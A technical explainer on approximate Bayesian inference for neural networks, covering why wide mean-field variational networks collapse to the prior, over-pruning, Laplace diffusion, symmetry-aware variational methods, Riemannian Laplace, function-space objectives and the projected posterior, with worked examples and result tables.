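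The proof first bounds the divergence. Since q could simply equal the prior, the optimal q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its divergence is therefore at most the improvement in expected fit over the prior, and that improvement can't exceed what perfect predictions would achieve. For single-output regression this gives

KL(q‖p) ≤ Σₙ (prior variance of the n-th output + yₙ²) / (2σ²).

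The right-hand side stays bounded as the network widens. With one observation y = 1, a prior variance of 1 and σ² = 0.1, it equals 10.

The second step shows that a bounded divergence buys less and less as the width M grows. Take one hidden layer. Because q treats the layers as independent, the mean output is

(1/√M) · Σₘ (mean outgoing weight of unit m) × (mean activation of unit m).

Under the prior, an odd activation has mean zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely and cancel. Moving the mean output away from zero therefore requires nonzero means in both layers. The divergence includes half the sum of all the squared means, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

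|mean output at x| ≤ 2(1 + ‖x‖/√d) · KL(q‖p) / √M,

where d is the number of inputs. A similar but longer argument shows that the variance also approaches its prior value at a rate of 1/√M.

With Gaussian noise, the expected fit depends only on the means and variances of the outputs. Once these approach their prior values, q fits the data almost no better than the prior does, so almost nothing offsets its divergence from the prior. The divergence must then also go to zero, so the whole predictive distribution converges to the prior's. For some other likelihoods, including the logistic one, Coker and colleagues proved convergence only for the mean and variance.

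A linear network, whose identity activation is odd, shows how abruptly the mean can be lost. Let the output at x = 1 be (u₁v₁ + … + u_M v_M)/√M, with standard Gaussian priors, and observe y = 1 with noise variance 0.1. By the AM-GM inequality, a mean output of μ adds at least √M·μ to the divergence, while it improves the fit by at most 10μ − 5μ². With 100 or more hidden units, the added divergence exceeds the improvement in fit for every positive μ, so the best mean-field prediction is exactly zero. With 25 units it is at most 0.5. The exact posterior mean for a wide network is about 0.91.

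In the average of K weights, by contrast, a mean of m adds only ½m² to the KL divergence for every K, because the mean depends on a single layer of weights. For this reason, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) note in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, an earlier version of the result, that a network with random, fixed hidden weights escapes the problem. This is true of the network's mean, but if the output weights are independent under q, its variance still reverts to the prior variance, exactly as in the table for K weights.

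### How wide is wide?

The 2021 paper tested networks with 125 to 32,000 hidden units on three small datasets: two points, 20 noisy points from a sine wave, and 27 winning times from Olympic marathons. The mean predictions approached zero as the width grew. The variances moved towards the prior variance but were still far from it at the largest widths. The results changed little when training started with very small variances and with means already fitted to the data, which suggests that the objective caused the failure rather than a poor starting point.

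In the later experiments by Coker and colleagues, networks with more than about 1,000 hidden units had a mean prediction within about 0.01 of zero after training on two observations, −1 and 1. For tanh networks on several real and synthetic datasets, test error rose with width.

The theorem's constants are much too loose to predict this. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, two observations at −1 and 1, and noise variance 0.01, the divergence bound is 200. Even the sharper constants that Coker and colleagues derive for a single layer guarantee a mean within 0.01 of zero at x = 1 only for networks with more than about 350 million hidden units.

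More data delay the collapse. In the linear network, N repeated observations have the same effect as dividing the noise variance by N, so the mean is certain to vanish only when M ≥ (10N)², which is 100 million units for 1,000 observations. For networks with L hidden layers, the bounds guarantee convergence to the prior if N^(L+1)/M goes to zero, so the guarantee requires far greater widths for deep networks. Coker and colleagues leave open whether the collapse itself requires greater widths in deep networks or their analysis just becomes looser with depth.

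### What a wide ReLU network can still learn

The activation has to be odd. For ReLU and other common activations that aren't odd, Coker and colleagues constructed datasets on which the optimal mean prediction stays away from the prior's at every width.

One construction starts from the prior and gives each of the M outgoing weights a mean of 1/√M. Its KL divergence from the prior is ½ at any width, because the M squared means sum to one. The mean output is then the average activation of a hidden unit under the prior. For ReLU this is positive, and with a single input it equals 0.40·√(1 + x²). If the data lie on this curve, the mean output can fit them while the divergence stays at ½.

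But the curve's shape is fixed. Multiplying the shift by c multiplies the curve by c and adds ½c² to the KL divergence. Any other change to the mean function of a network with one hidden layer still requires both layers to change, so by the same inequality it shrinks with width. A very wide network can therefore learn little more than the scale of this one curve. The curve takes the same value at x and −x, so it can't equal −1 at one and 1 at the other.

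The experiments are consistent with this. With about four million hidden units, a ReLU network fitted the constructed dataset but stayed close to the prior on the two observations −1 and 1. On other datasets, ReLU networks fitted the data less well as they grew wider, but it was unclear whether they were converging to the prior.

### A good solution that is not the optimum

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Liberty or Depth*. With two hidden layers and enough width, a mean-field distribution can match the predictive distribution of any reasonably smooth posterior as closely as we like. In their construction, part of the network supplies random noise, and the remaining weights, which are almost deterministic, turn the noise and the input into an output with the required distribution. The guarantee covers the output at each input separately, but not how outputs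 at different inputs vary together.

We can see how extra layers help by returning to the model with two weights and the noiseless observation w₁ + w₂ = 2. No distribution with independent weights can match its exact posterior, which lies along a line. A linear network with two hidden units can:

f(x) = 1·(x₁ + x₂) + v·(x₁ − x₂)/√2,

where v has a standard Gaussian distribution and all the other weights are fixed. The weights are independent, yet the output at (1, 1) is always 2, and the free direction keeps its full prior variance.

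Fixing the other weights makes the KL divergence from the prior large. Holding each of them to a ten-thousandth of its prior variance adds at least 4.1 nats, or 4.1 million nats for a million weights. In the first step of their proof, Coker and colleagues show that the divergence of the optimal q stays below a bound that doesn't grow with width. In a wide enough network, the distribution that Farquhar and colleagues construct exists but has a far lower ELBO than the prior. They acknowledge that their proposition doesn't show that variational inference will find such a distribution, and Kurle and colleagues reconcile the two results in the same way.

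Farquhar and colleagues also offer evidence that the exact posteriors of deep networks are closer to mean-field than those of shallow ones. They sampled posteriors of small networks with the No-U-Turn Sampler and fitted two Gaussians to a single mode, one with a full covariance and one with a diagonal covariance. The diagonal fit was much worse in shallow networks, but the difference almost disappeared with depth. However, every network had about 1,000 weights, so the deeper ones were also narrower. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens as networks widen.

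At larger scales, they found no visible difference in test log-likelihood between diagonal and low-rank covariances on CIFAR-100. The comparison used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent visits. SWAG doesn't maximize the ELBO, so it avoids the pressure towards the prior.

### Over-pruning

At moderate widths, the same pressure often switches off some hidden units instead of returning the whole network to the prior. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a mean-field network with 50 tanh units on the Boston Housing dataset. In 39 of the units, the approximate posterior for the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero, and the posteriors for the incoming weights had returned to the prior. The data left most of those outgoing weights highly uncertain, so a correct posterior would not have been concentrated near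 zero for them.

A linear unit with p incoming weights shows why the outgoing weight is the one to shrink. If all the weights have mean zero, the unit adds only noise to the output, with variance proportional to the outgoing variance t times the sum of the incoming variances. Let c be the number of examples divided by the noise variance, and let the inputs have mean square one. With standard Gaussian priors, the best variances satisfy

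t = 1/(1 + c·p·s), s = 1/(1 + c·t),

where s is the variance of each incoming weight. For 13 inputs, 500 examples and noise variance 0.1, each incoming weight keeps 92% of its prior variance, while the outgoing weight's standard deviation drops to 0.004. Shrinking one outgoing weight is much cheaper than shrinking 13 incoming ones.

If we divide the output by √M, as Coker and colleagues do, pruning gives way to the collapse onto the prior as the network gets wider. A noisy unit adds less variance in a wider network, and c falls by a factor of M. The outgoing weight's variance still falls to 0.08% of its prior value at 50 units, but it stays at 94% at a million units because the noise from one unit is no longer worth removing.

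Trippe and Turner ruled out two simpler explanations, a misspecified model and poor initialization. They generated data from a network with weights drawn from the prior, so the model was correct, and started the optimization at the true weights with low uncertainty. The network still lost units, although fewer with 100 data points than with five. On Boston Housing, the averaged predictions for the training data improved at first and then worsened as the ELBO continued to rise, so the approximation was underfitting.

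They also found that more flexible approximations could predict worse. They compared the usual mean-field method with a version in which the weights' variances are fixed, so that it can't prune, and another that allows correlations within each layer. Higher test log-likelihoods are better:

| Dataset | Fixed variances | Mean-field | Correlated within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
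| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Power | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

Fixed variances had a sizeable advantage over mean-field only on the yacht data. The correlated version did worst throughout, but Trippe and Turner couldn't use the same technique to reduce its gradient noise, so optimization may be part of the reason.

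### Training large networks

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) showed that mean-field training can work at scale. Their optimizer, IVON, maximizes the ELBO directly and uses nearly the same compute as Adam, the standard optimizer. They trained versions of the language model GPT-2 from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens. The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a validation perplexity (lower is better) of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW, a variant of Adam. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for stochastic gradient descent.

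Weights drawn from IVON's posterior kept what the network had learned, unlike those drawn in sampled Laplace. On ImageNet, predicting with the mean weights alone gave 77.3% accuracy, and averaging predictions over 64 draws raised this slightly.

These results don't contradict the collapse theorem, which assumes an odd activation and a fixed dataset as the width grows. GPT-2 and ResNets don't use odd activations, and GPT-2's layers are at most a few thousand units wide, far fewer than the billions of tokens in its dataset. In the linear network, the width needed to guarantee that the mean vanishes grows with the square of the number of observations.

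The optimizer also matters. IVON keeps a running estimate h of each weight's curvature and sets the weight's variance to

1/(N(h + δ)),

where δ is the weight decay. A weight with zero curvature would have the prior variance, 1/(Nδ). Shen and colleagues start h at a constant, typically between 0.01 and 1, and report that values that are too small can destabilize training. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the initial variances are therefore at most 1% of the prior's.

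They also update h very slowly. At the rate they recommend, 0.7% of h's initial value remains after 100,000 steps. If h starts at 0.1, a weight with no curvature would end with only about 13% of its prior variance. Part of IVON's success may therefore come from stopping before the variances reach the optimum of the ELBO. On CIFAR-10, an older method that also fits a mean-field Gaussian reached 91.1%, while IVON reached 92.7%, so the choice of family can't explain all of the older method's weakness.

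Another approach is to make fewer weights random. Kurle and colleagues point to a 2020 method by Dusenberry and colleagues that trains each weight matrix as usual and multiplies it by a random matrix of rank one. The divergence then has terms only for the few numbers that define the rank-one matrix, instead of for every weight.

Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, remove the divergence from the objective. They start q at the prior and maximize only the expected fit. This need not destroy all uncertainty, because in an overparameterized model many wide distributions fit the data as perfectly as the best single weight setting. Which of these optimal solutions gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts.

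For a linear model, write each draw as w = μ + Sz, where z is standard Gaussian noise and S is a matrix. With one training input x, the expected squared error is

(y − x·μ)² + ‖Sᵀx‖².

Its gradient changes only the components of μ and S along x. Training removes the variance in that direction and leaves all other directions as they were in the prior. Wenger and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is the closest to the prior, in Wasserstein distance, among those that fit every example exactly. If the prior variances are equal and S starts with full rank, it is the exact posterior for noiseless data.

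The method wouldn't work with independent weights. If S is diagonal, the squared error penalizes the variance of every weight whose input isn't zero, so training shrinks those variances to zero, even along the free directions. Wenger and colleagues therefore use a dense S, usually with far fewer columns than rows to save memory. With R columns, the draws can vary in at most R directions, so a network with millions of free directions has no uncertainty in most of them. Their theorem doesn't cover nonlinear networks, where they expect gradient descent to have a more complex effect. They still report results competitive with other Bayesian methods, with little more computation than ordinary training.

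## Should weights that give the same function count as one point?

Laplace approximations and mean-field variational inference both place a Gaussian in weight space, where two sets of weights that compute the same function can be far apart. Roy and colleagues propose treating equivalent weights as a single point and measuring distance by how much the network's outputs change. Their proposal addresses a defect of the Laplace approximation, but part of the argument for it relies on a property that the exact posterior doesn't have.

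### Measuring distance by outputs

In this scheme, two weight settings belong to the same equivalence class if they are joined by a continuous path that keeps every training output constant. Distances between classes are defined using the lengths of small steps in the weights. With Gaussian noise of unit variance, the total squared change in the training outputs over a small step v is vᵀ(GGN)v, and the length of the step is its square root. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two settings is the length of the shortest path between them.

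With one training input, x = 1, the unit w₁·ReLU(w₂x) outputs 6 at both (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3) and (6, 1). These weights are about 4.5 apart in ordinary distance, but their new distance is zero because a hyperbola of constant output joins them. Moving from (2, 3) to (2, 2) covers an ordinary distance of only 1 but a new distance of 2, because the output falls from 6 to 4.

Requiring a path puts some equivalent weights in separate classes. A linear unit w₁w₂x computes the same function at (2, 3) and (−2, −3), but any path between them must cross a point where one weight is zero. The product w₁w₂ must fall from 6 to 0 and rise back to 6, so the distance is 12. The classes therefore group weights connected by continuous changes that preserve the function, but weights that differ by sign flips or swaps can remain separate.

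Roy and colleagues prove that this distance and a second one agree about which classes are close. The second distance counts the ordinary weight-space length of jumps between classes and ignores movement within a class. The proof assumes that the eigenvalues of JJᵀ stay above a fixed positive number at every weight setting. This assumption fails for a tanh or ReLU network with several training examples, because when all the weights are zero, only the output bias affects the outputs to first order. The theorem is easier to accept as a description of the region around a trained network.

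### A random walk across classes

Laplace diffusion replaces the single Gaussian draw with a random walk that starts at the MAP estimate. At each step, we compute the eigenvectors uᵢ of the GGN matrix with nonzero eigenvalues λᵢ, and update the weights by

w ← w + √h · Σᵢ εᵢuᵢ/√(λᵢ + α),

where h is the step size, α is the prior precision and each εᵢ is a fresh standard Gaussian number. We then recompute the GGN matrix at the new weights. A single step with h = 1 gives the determined part of an ordinary Laplace draw. Shorter steps let the walk turn as the free and determined directions turn. A complete version would also include a drift term for the changing matrix, which Roy and colleagues drop because it is expensive.

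Steps are shorter where the output is more sensitive to the weights. For the unit trained at x = 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a typical full step has length 0.028 at (2, 3) and 0.016 at (6, 1). Both steps change the output by about 0.1.

Laplace diffusion uses the original network to predict, yet it reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST and 90.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6% and 86.3% for linearized Laplace. However, the linearized draws also had the full prior variance in every direction outside the leading eigenvectors that Roy and colleagues computed, while the diffusion doesn't move in those directions. The image benchmarks don't include linearized draws restricted to the same eigenvectors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from following the curves and how much from adding less noise.

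The walk also takes a lot of computation. With the step size of 0.05 used for MNIST, one unit of time takes 20 steps. The 20 draws start at the same weights but then separate, so together they need about 380 eigendecompositions, compared with one for a Laplace approximation. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, storing 5,000 eigenvectors takes about 5.4 gigabytes, and the time for each decomposition grows with the square of the number of eigenvectors. Roy and colleagues doubt that the usual diagonal and block-diagonal shortcuts would be suitable, because they don't preserve the equivalence classes.

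### Does each function have one density?

Roy and colleagues motivate this by claiming that the true posterior gives the same density to all weights that represent the same function. This is false for the Gaussian prior they use. Equivalent weights have the same likelihood, but balanced weights have a higher prior density, so their posterior density is also higher.

No posterior with a finite total probability can give all rescaled versions of the same weights equal density. If w₁ ranges from 2 to 4 and w₂ from 1 to 2, the weights form a rectangle. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ moves it to a new rectangle that has the same area and contains the same functions. Repeating this gives infinitely many rectangles that don't overlap. If equivalent weights had equal densities, every rectangle would have the same probability, and the total would be infinite.

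Within a class, the exact posterior has the same distribution as the prior. The likelihood depends only on the training outputs, so it multiplies the prior density at every point in the class by the same factor. The data therefore change only the total probability of each class. This generalizes the result for linear models, where the free component keeps its prior conditional distribution given the determined component.

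Only the resulting distribution over functions matters for prediction. Suppose we draw a weight pair from the posterior of this unit and replace it with the balanced pair that has the same slope. The new distribution gives (6, 1) zero probability but makes the same predictions as the posterior. Equal densities also don't guarantee a good fit, since a Gaussian prior gives swapped networks equal densities before we observe any data.

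A more basic problem with comparing densities is that they depend on the coordinates. Suppose the logarithm of a positive weight w has a standard Gaussian distribution. Its density is highest at log w = 0, which means w = 1. The density of w itself is highest at w = 0.37, because equal intervals of log w correspond to shorter intervals of w near zero. The probability that w lies between 0.37 and 1 is 34% in both coordinates.

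A change of coordinates relabels the points of weight space, whereas rescaling a ReLU unit moves to a different point with the same function. Roy and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of coordinate changes by Kristiadi and colleagues, which studies how a metric, or rule for measuring small distances, must change with the coordinates. If the metric changes this way, density per unit of volume under that metric stays the same. The GGN matrix can't provide such a measure of volume for an overparameterized network, because it gives steps along the free directions zero length, and so every region has zero volume.

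### Different answers for the same function

A better reason to care about equivalent weights is that a Laplace approximation can give different predictions depending on which of them training finds, while the exact posterior has only one predictive distribution for the same data. For the same unit with one training input at x = 0.1, unit noise and α = 1, linearized Laplace gives the output at x = 1 a standard deviation of 3.4 if training ends at (2, 3), 5.2 if it ends at (6, 1), and 9.9 if it ends at (60, 0.1).

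Laplace diffusion doesn't fully remove this dependence, because its steps also contain α. At the three settings, its first step has the same relative spread as linearized Laplace. Without α, all three settings would give a standard deviation of 10 to first order, but the prior would no longer limit the uncertainty in weakly determined directions.

### What merging can discard

Merging weights that compute the same function everywhere is harmless, but the equivalence classes here only require the same outputs on the training data. In the quadratic fitted to two points, all values of c belong to the same class, even though the prediction at x = 2 is 2 + 2c, which varies with c. With negligible noise, Laplace diffusion starts at c = ½ and stays there, so it predicts 3 at x = 2 with no uncertainty, whereas the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1.41 at that point.

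Roy and colleagues also define a second walk that moves only within a class. It has zero variance at the training inputs but can vary elsewhere. In the model with two weights and the observation w₁ + w₂ = 2, with noise of variance 0.01, each walk gives one part of the exact answer:

| New input | Variance, walk across classes | Variance, walk within a class | Variance, exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
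| (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For the sine-curve example, Roy and colleagues alternated the two kinds of steps to obtain the full distribution. On the image benchmarks, they used only the walk across classes.

The benchmarks are consistent with this loss of uncertainty. In tests of whether uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, Laplace diffusion scored 0.911 and the MAP estimate (the trained network alone) scored 0.907 for networks trained on MNIST and shown Fashion-MNIST. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, the scores were 0.862 and 0.878. Laplace diffusion was therefore about as good as the MAP estimate at recognizing unfamiliar images, although it did better than linearized Laplace in both cases. These networks have fewer weights than training outputs, so the loss of uncertainty may be less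 complete than in the quadratic.

### Averaging over permutations

Weights that differ only by a swap of hidden units should be treated equally. A swap changes neither the network's function nor its density under the usual Gaussian prior, so the exact posterior gives every reordered copy the same density. A single Gaussian fitted by variational inference doesn't, and it may be centered between two copies instead of on one.

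Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, tested this on an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unit variance. They fitted one Gaussian by minimizing its divergence from the mixture, starting at one of the two peaks. The fitted Gaussian moved to the midpoint when the peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart, and stayed on one peak when they were farther apart.

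The midpoint between two weight settings that give the same function can be a poor network. For example, ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) computes 0.2|x| when (w₁, w₂) is either (0.2, −0.2) or (−0.2, 0.2), but it outputs zero everywhere at their midpoint, (0, 0).

Their remedy is to replace the approximate posterior q with its average over all reorderings of the hidden units. Drawing from this average is the same as drawing from q and then shuffling the units. Since shuffling doesn't change the function, the average and q make identical predictions. The benefit has to come from training, where the ELBO becomes

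expected fit − KL(q‖prior) + I,

where I is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the entropy of q. Every copy fits the data equally well and has the same prior density, so only the entropy changes. The term I is also the mutual information between the weights and the shuffle, or how much a draw tells us about which shuffle produced it. It is zero if q treats all units alike. If the copies don't overlap, it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of reorderings, which is about 212 for the network with 1,741 weights.

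This term discourages q from sitting between copies, where they overlap. Once they are well separated, I is constant and no longer affects training.

Summing over 10⁹² reorderings is infeasible, so Gelberg and colleagues estimate the entropy by comparing each draw's density under q with its densities under K − 1 random reorderings. The estimate is too low on average but approaches the correct value as K grows.

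| Test | Standard mean-field | Averaged over reorderings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on 0.2·\|x\|, two weights | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| MNIST accuracy, 5 hidden units | 88.38% | 88.41% |
| MNIST accuracy, 30 hidden units | 95.43% | 95.55% |

In the two-weight test, the standard deviations across seeds were 0.19 and 0.16, larger than the improvement. The MNIST results, which use K = 20, had standard deviations of only about 0.02 percentage points. However, Gelberg and colleagues describe the seeds as part of the evaluation on the test set, so these figures may leave out the variation between training runs.

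They attribute the larger gain at 30 units to reordered copies being closer together in wider networks. Their theorem shows that the distance from any weight setting to its nearest reordered copy, divided by the length of the weight vector, goes to zero as the hidden layer widens. But whether a Gaussian ends up between two copies depends on their distance divided by the posterior's width. The theorem doesn't determine that ratio, because the length of the weight vector usually grows with the number of units.

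The estimator is also unlikely to sample the nearby copies. Thirty units have about 2.7 × 10³² reorderings, and only 435 of them swap a single pair, so nineteen random reorderings will almost never include one of these swaps. On average, a random reordering leaves only one unit in place. Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling nearby reorderings more often, mainly because the estimate becomes noisier in larger models. Until someone tests this, the small gains on MNIST are weak evidence that interpolation between copies causes much of the underfitting in ordinary networks.

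The method doesn't extend directly to rescaling. Gelberg and colleagues say that most of their analysis should carry over to finite or compact groups of symmetries, which have a uniform average. The rescalings of a ReLU unit don't, because no uniform distribution over them has total probability one, for the same reason that the infinitely many rectangles couldn't all have equal probability.

### Following the loss surface

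Riemannian Laplace, the method of Bergamin and colleagues, bends the Gaussian's draws without grouping equivalent weights. It treats the regularized training loss L as the height of a surface above weight space and measures distance along that surface. The metric is

M(w) = I + ∇L∇Lᵀ,

where I is now the identity matrix and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. A step that changes the loss is longer than it looks in weight space, because it also goes up or down.

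To draw a sample, we take a vector from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and use it as the starting velocity of a geodesic, the curved-surface equivalent of a straight line. We follow this path c(t) for one unit of time by solving

c″ = −∇L · (c′ᵀHc′)/(1 + ‖∇L‖²),

where c′ is the velocity, c″ the acceleration and H the Hessian of the loss. The gradient is zero at the MAP estimate, so the path starts out straight. As it climbs the side of a valley, it bends back towards lower loss. Starting at the weights (2.45, 2.45) of the single unit, it can therefore follow the hyperbola instead of leaving it along the tangent.

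Bergamin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 5,000 MNIST images. Riemannian Laplace reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for the MAP estimate, 94.9% for linearized Laplace and 88.7% for sampled Laplace. It also had a lower negative log-likelihood than all three on six small tabular datasets. In a two-dimensional classification problem, its negative log-likelihood was about 0.29 whether or not they tuned the prior precision, while linearized Laplace had 0.325 with tuning and 0.403 without.

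Part of this good fit comes from the path staying too close to the MAP estimate. We can check this in a model with one weight and an exactly Gaussian posterior, where the ordinary Laplace approximation is already correct. The distance travelled along the surface equals the length of the starting vector, so climbing leaves less distance for moving the weight. Here is where a draw that should end two standard deviations from the MAP estimate ends instead:

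| Standard deviation of the exact posterior | Final distance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 |

So the method understates the uncertainty most in the directions that the data determine best. The size of the error depends on the weight's units, so this metric doesn't treat rescaled networks alike either. Bergamin and colleagues note a related problem. When they combine their method with linearization, the surface can restrict the paths too much. Using a random batch of the data to define the surface for each draw partly relieves this.

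They also observe that the final weights can have a lower loss than the starting weights, so some of the advantage over the MAP estimate may come from further optimization.

Every draw requires solving a differential equation, with a gradient and a Hessian-vector product at each evaluation. The compute per evaluation grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and larger networks need more solver steps. Bergamin and colleagues therefore used only small networks.

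Roy and colleagues cite a 2023 variant by Yu and colleagues that uses the Fisher information metric, which measures how much a step in the weights changes the predicted output distribution. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this metric is the same everywhere, so its geodesics are straight lines and following them would leave a correct Gaussian unchanged.

### Inference over functions

Another way to avoid the problem is to define the approximation's objective on functions. The general idea is to replace the divergence between two distributions over weights with the divergence between the distributions of outputs they produce. Gelberg and colleagues cite two such methods, by Sun and colleagues (2019) and Rudner and colleagues (2022).

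The two divergences differ by a simple amount. If f is the function computed by the weights w, then

KL over weights = KL over functions + average KL over weights given the function.

The last term measures how far q departs from the prior within each set of weights that compute the same function. It is zero for the exact posterior, which follows the prior within each set. If a Gaussian with independent weights can't do the same, the ELBO penalizes it for a mismatch that doesn't affect its predictions.

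When a model's output is the average of K weights, measuring the divergence only on the observed output removes the invariance gap that Kurle and colleagues computed. The gap then no longer pushes the approximate posterior back toward the prior.

But a function has infinitely many outputs, so in practice we have to measure the divergence at a finite set of inputs. If the set contains only the training input, the objective doesn't depend on predictions elsewhere. The best mean-field distribution would then have the correct variance at the training input but far too little at other inputs.

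Adding inputs makes the objective sensitive to other predictions but brings back the original conflict. Suppose we measure the divergence at n inputs whose outputs are independent under the prior, each with variance 1, and observe only one of them with noise variance 0.1. A mean-field Gaussian with equal variances for all the weights has the same variance at every one of these inputs. Its best value is 0.1n/(0.1n + 1):

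| Inputs used for the divergence | Best mean-field variance at every input | Exact variance at the observed input | Exact variance at the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | – |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 1 |

This is the earlier mean-field formula with the number of inputs in place of the number of weights. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 weights, the outputs determine every weight, so the two objectives are the same. Measuring divergence on functions removes the penalty for redundant weights, but the weights must still be correlated for the approximation to have low uncertainty about one output and high uncertainty about another.

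## Can the posterior be confined to the directions the data leave free?

In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg propose the projected posterior, a Gaussian with the same variance in every free direction and none in the determined directions. It is the simplest Gaussian that leaves no uncertainty about the training outputs but some about others. When Roy and colleagues ran Laplace diffusion on images, it instead moved only along the determined directions.

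### Fixed on the training data, free elsewhere

Let ŵ be the trained weights and P the matrix that projects onto the free directions. If the rows of the Jacobian J are independent, P = I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J. The projected posterior is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance P/α. To sample from it, we draw a random step with variance 1/α in every weight, remove the component along directions the data determine, and add the rest to ŵ.

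Every sample therefore has the form ŵ + v with Jv = 0. At an input x, the linearized network predicts

f(x, ŵ) + J(x)v.

If x is a training input, the rows of J(x) are also rows of J, so the second term is zero. All samples therefore reproduce the trained network's predictions on the training data exactly.

At a new input, the variance summed over the outputs is ‖P·J(x)ᵀ‖²/α, where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. This is positive unless every row of J(x) is a combination of the training rows. In the quadratic fitted to two points, J(x) = (x², x, 1) and the variance is

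x²(x − 1)²/(2α).

With α = 1, it is zero at the training inputs 0 and 1, about 0.03 halfway between them, and 2 at x = 2.

*Bayes without Underfitting* concludes that unfamiliar data are guaranteed to have a higher variance than the training data. But a new photograph of a familiar object usually has a positive variance too, and the guarantee doesn't establish whether its variance is lower than an unfamiliar object's. The guarantee also fails for some unfamiliar inputs. If we train the two-weight model on the input (1, 1), the variance at (2, 2) is zero, because the new input is a multiple of the old one.

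### Exact, under extreme assumptions

The projected posterior is the exact posterior of a simplified model in which the network is linear in its weights, the data have no noise, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on ŵ with equal variances. This is the zero-noise limit described earlier, applied to the linearized network.

A prior centred on the trained weights ŵ uses the data twice, but this is harmless if ŵ is a true MAP estimate. At a MAP estimate, the pull of weight decay towards zero exactly balances the pull of the data, which acts only along the determined directions. So ŵ has no component along the free directions, and a prior centred on zero gives the same posterior. Training often stops before reaching such an estimate, as Laurent and colleagues found in their small networks.

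Linearity is a more serious assumption. In the earlier example with 100 hidden units and one noiseless observation, the Laplace Gaussian was a projected posterior, because it had no variance in the direction the data determined. But the original network underfitted badly when run with samples from this posterior. The projected posterior avoids underfitting only if we also linearize the network.

The projected posterior is also close to linearized Laplace with a full covariance. They differ only in the directions the data determine, where linearized Laplace keeps some variance. Miani and colleagues count the resulting variance at the training inputs as underfitting. This is harsh, since the mean prediction is still that of the trained network and the variance, averaged over the training outputs, is at most the noise variance. The stronger argument for the projected posterior is that it keeps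 all the correlations between weights, even in networks too large to compute a full Laplace covariance for.

### Choosing the prior variance

We can choose α by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With D weights and k determined directions, the Laplace estimate of its logarithm depends on α through

(D/2)·ln α − (α/2)‖ŵ‖² − ½ Σ ln(λᵢ + α),

where the sum runs over all D directions. Each free direction has λᵢ = 0, so it contributes −½ ln α to the sum and cancels its share of the first term. If the other eigenvalues are much larger than α, their logarithms hardly change with α. That leaves

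(k/2)·ln α − (α/2)‖ŵ‖²,

which is highest at

α = k/‖ŵ‖².

The preprint of *Bayes without Underfitting* gives α as ‖ŵ‖²/k, but the equation in its proof leads to k/‖ŵ‖². For the quadratic, ŵ = (½, ½, 0) and k = 2, so α = 4 and the prediction at x = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.71. The inverted formula would give α = ¼ and a standard deviation of 2.83. This mistake would affect predicted probabilities, but not tests that only rank inputs by their variance, since α scales every variance equally.

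If some eigenvalues are not much larger than α, the effective dimension takes the place of k in the formula.

If ŵ has no free component, the formula sets the variance in each free direction to the average squared size of ŵ along the determined directions. Without weight decay, ŵ can have a large free component, which makes the variance far too large. Suppose the 1,741-weight network starts with random weights of variance τ² and training on four points barely moves them. Then ‖ŵ‖² is still about 1,741τ², and with k = 4 the formula sets the variance in every free direction to about 435τ².

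### One batch at a time

Computing P directly requires inverting JJᵀ, which has a row and a column for every training output. MNIST has 600,000 training outputs, so just storing this matrix would take about 1.4 terabytes.

A direction is free for the whole training set only if it is free for every batch. Miani and colleagues therefore use alternating projections, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. They project a random step onto the free directions of the first batch, project the result onto those of the second, and so on through the data. They repeat the whole round until the step hardly changes, because each projection can partly undo the previous ones.

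The quadratic gives a small example with one training point per batch. The first point leaves the plane w₃ = 0 free, and the second leaves the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0 free. To project onto the first plane, we set the third entry to zero. To project onto the second, we subtract the average of the three entries from each of them. Starting from the step (3, 1, 1), we get:

| Rounds | Step | Change in output at x = 0 | Change in output at x = 1 |
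|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | (1.67, −0.33, −1.33) | −1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | (1.22, −0.78, −0.44) | −0.44 | 0 |
| 3 | (1.07, −0.93, −0.15) | −0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | (1.02, −0.98, −0.05) | −0.05 | 0 |

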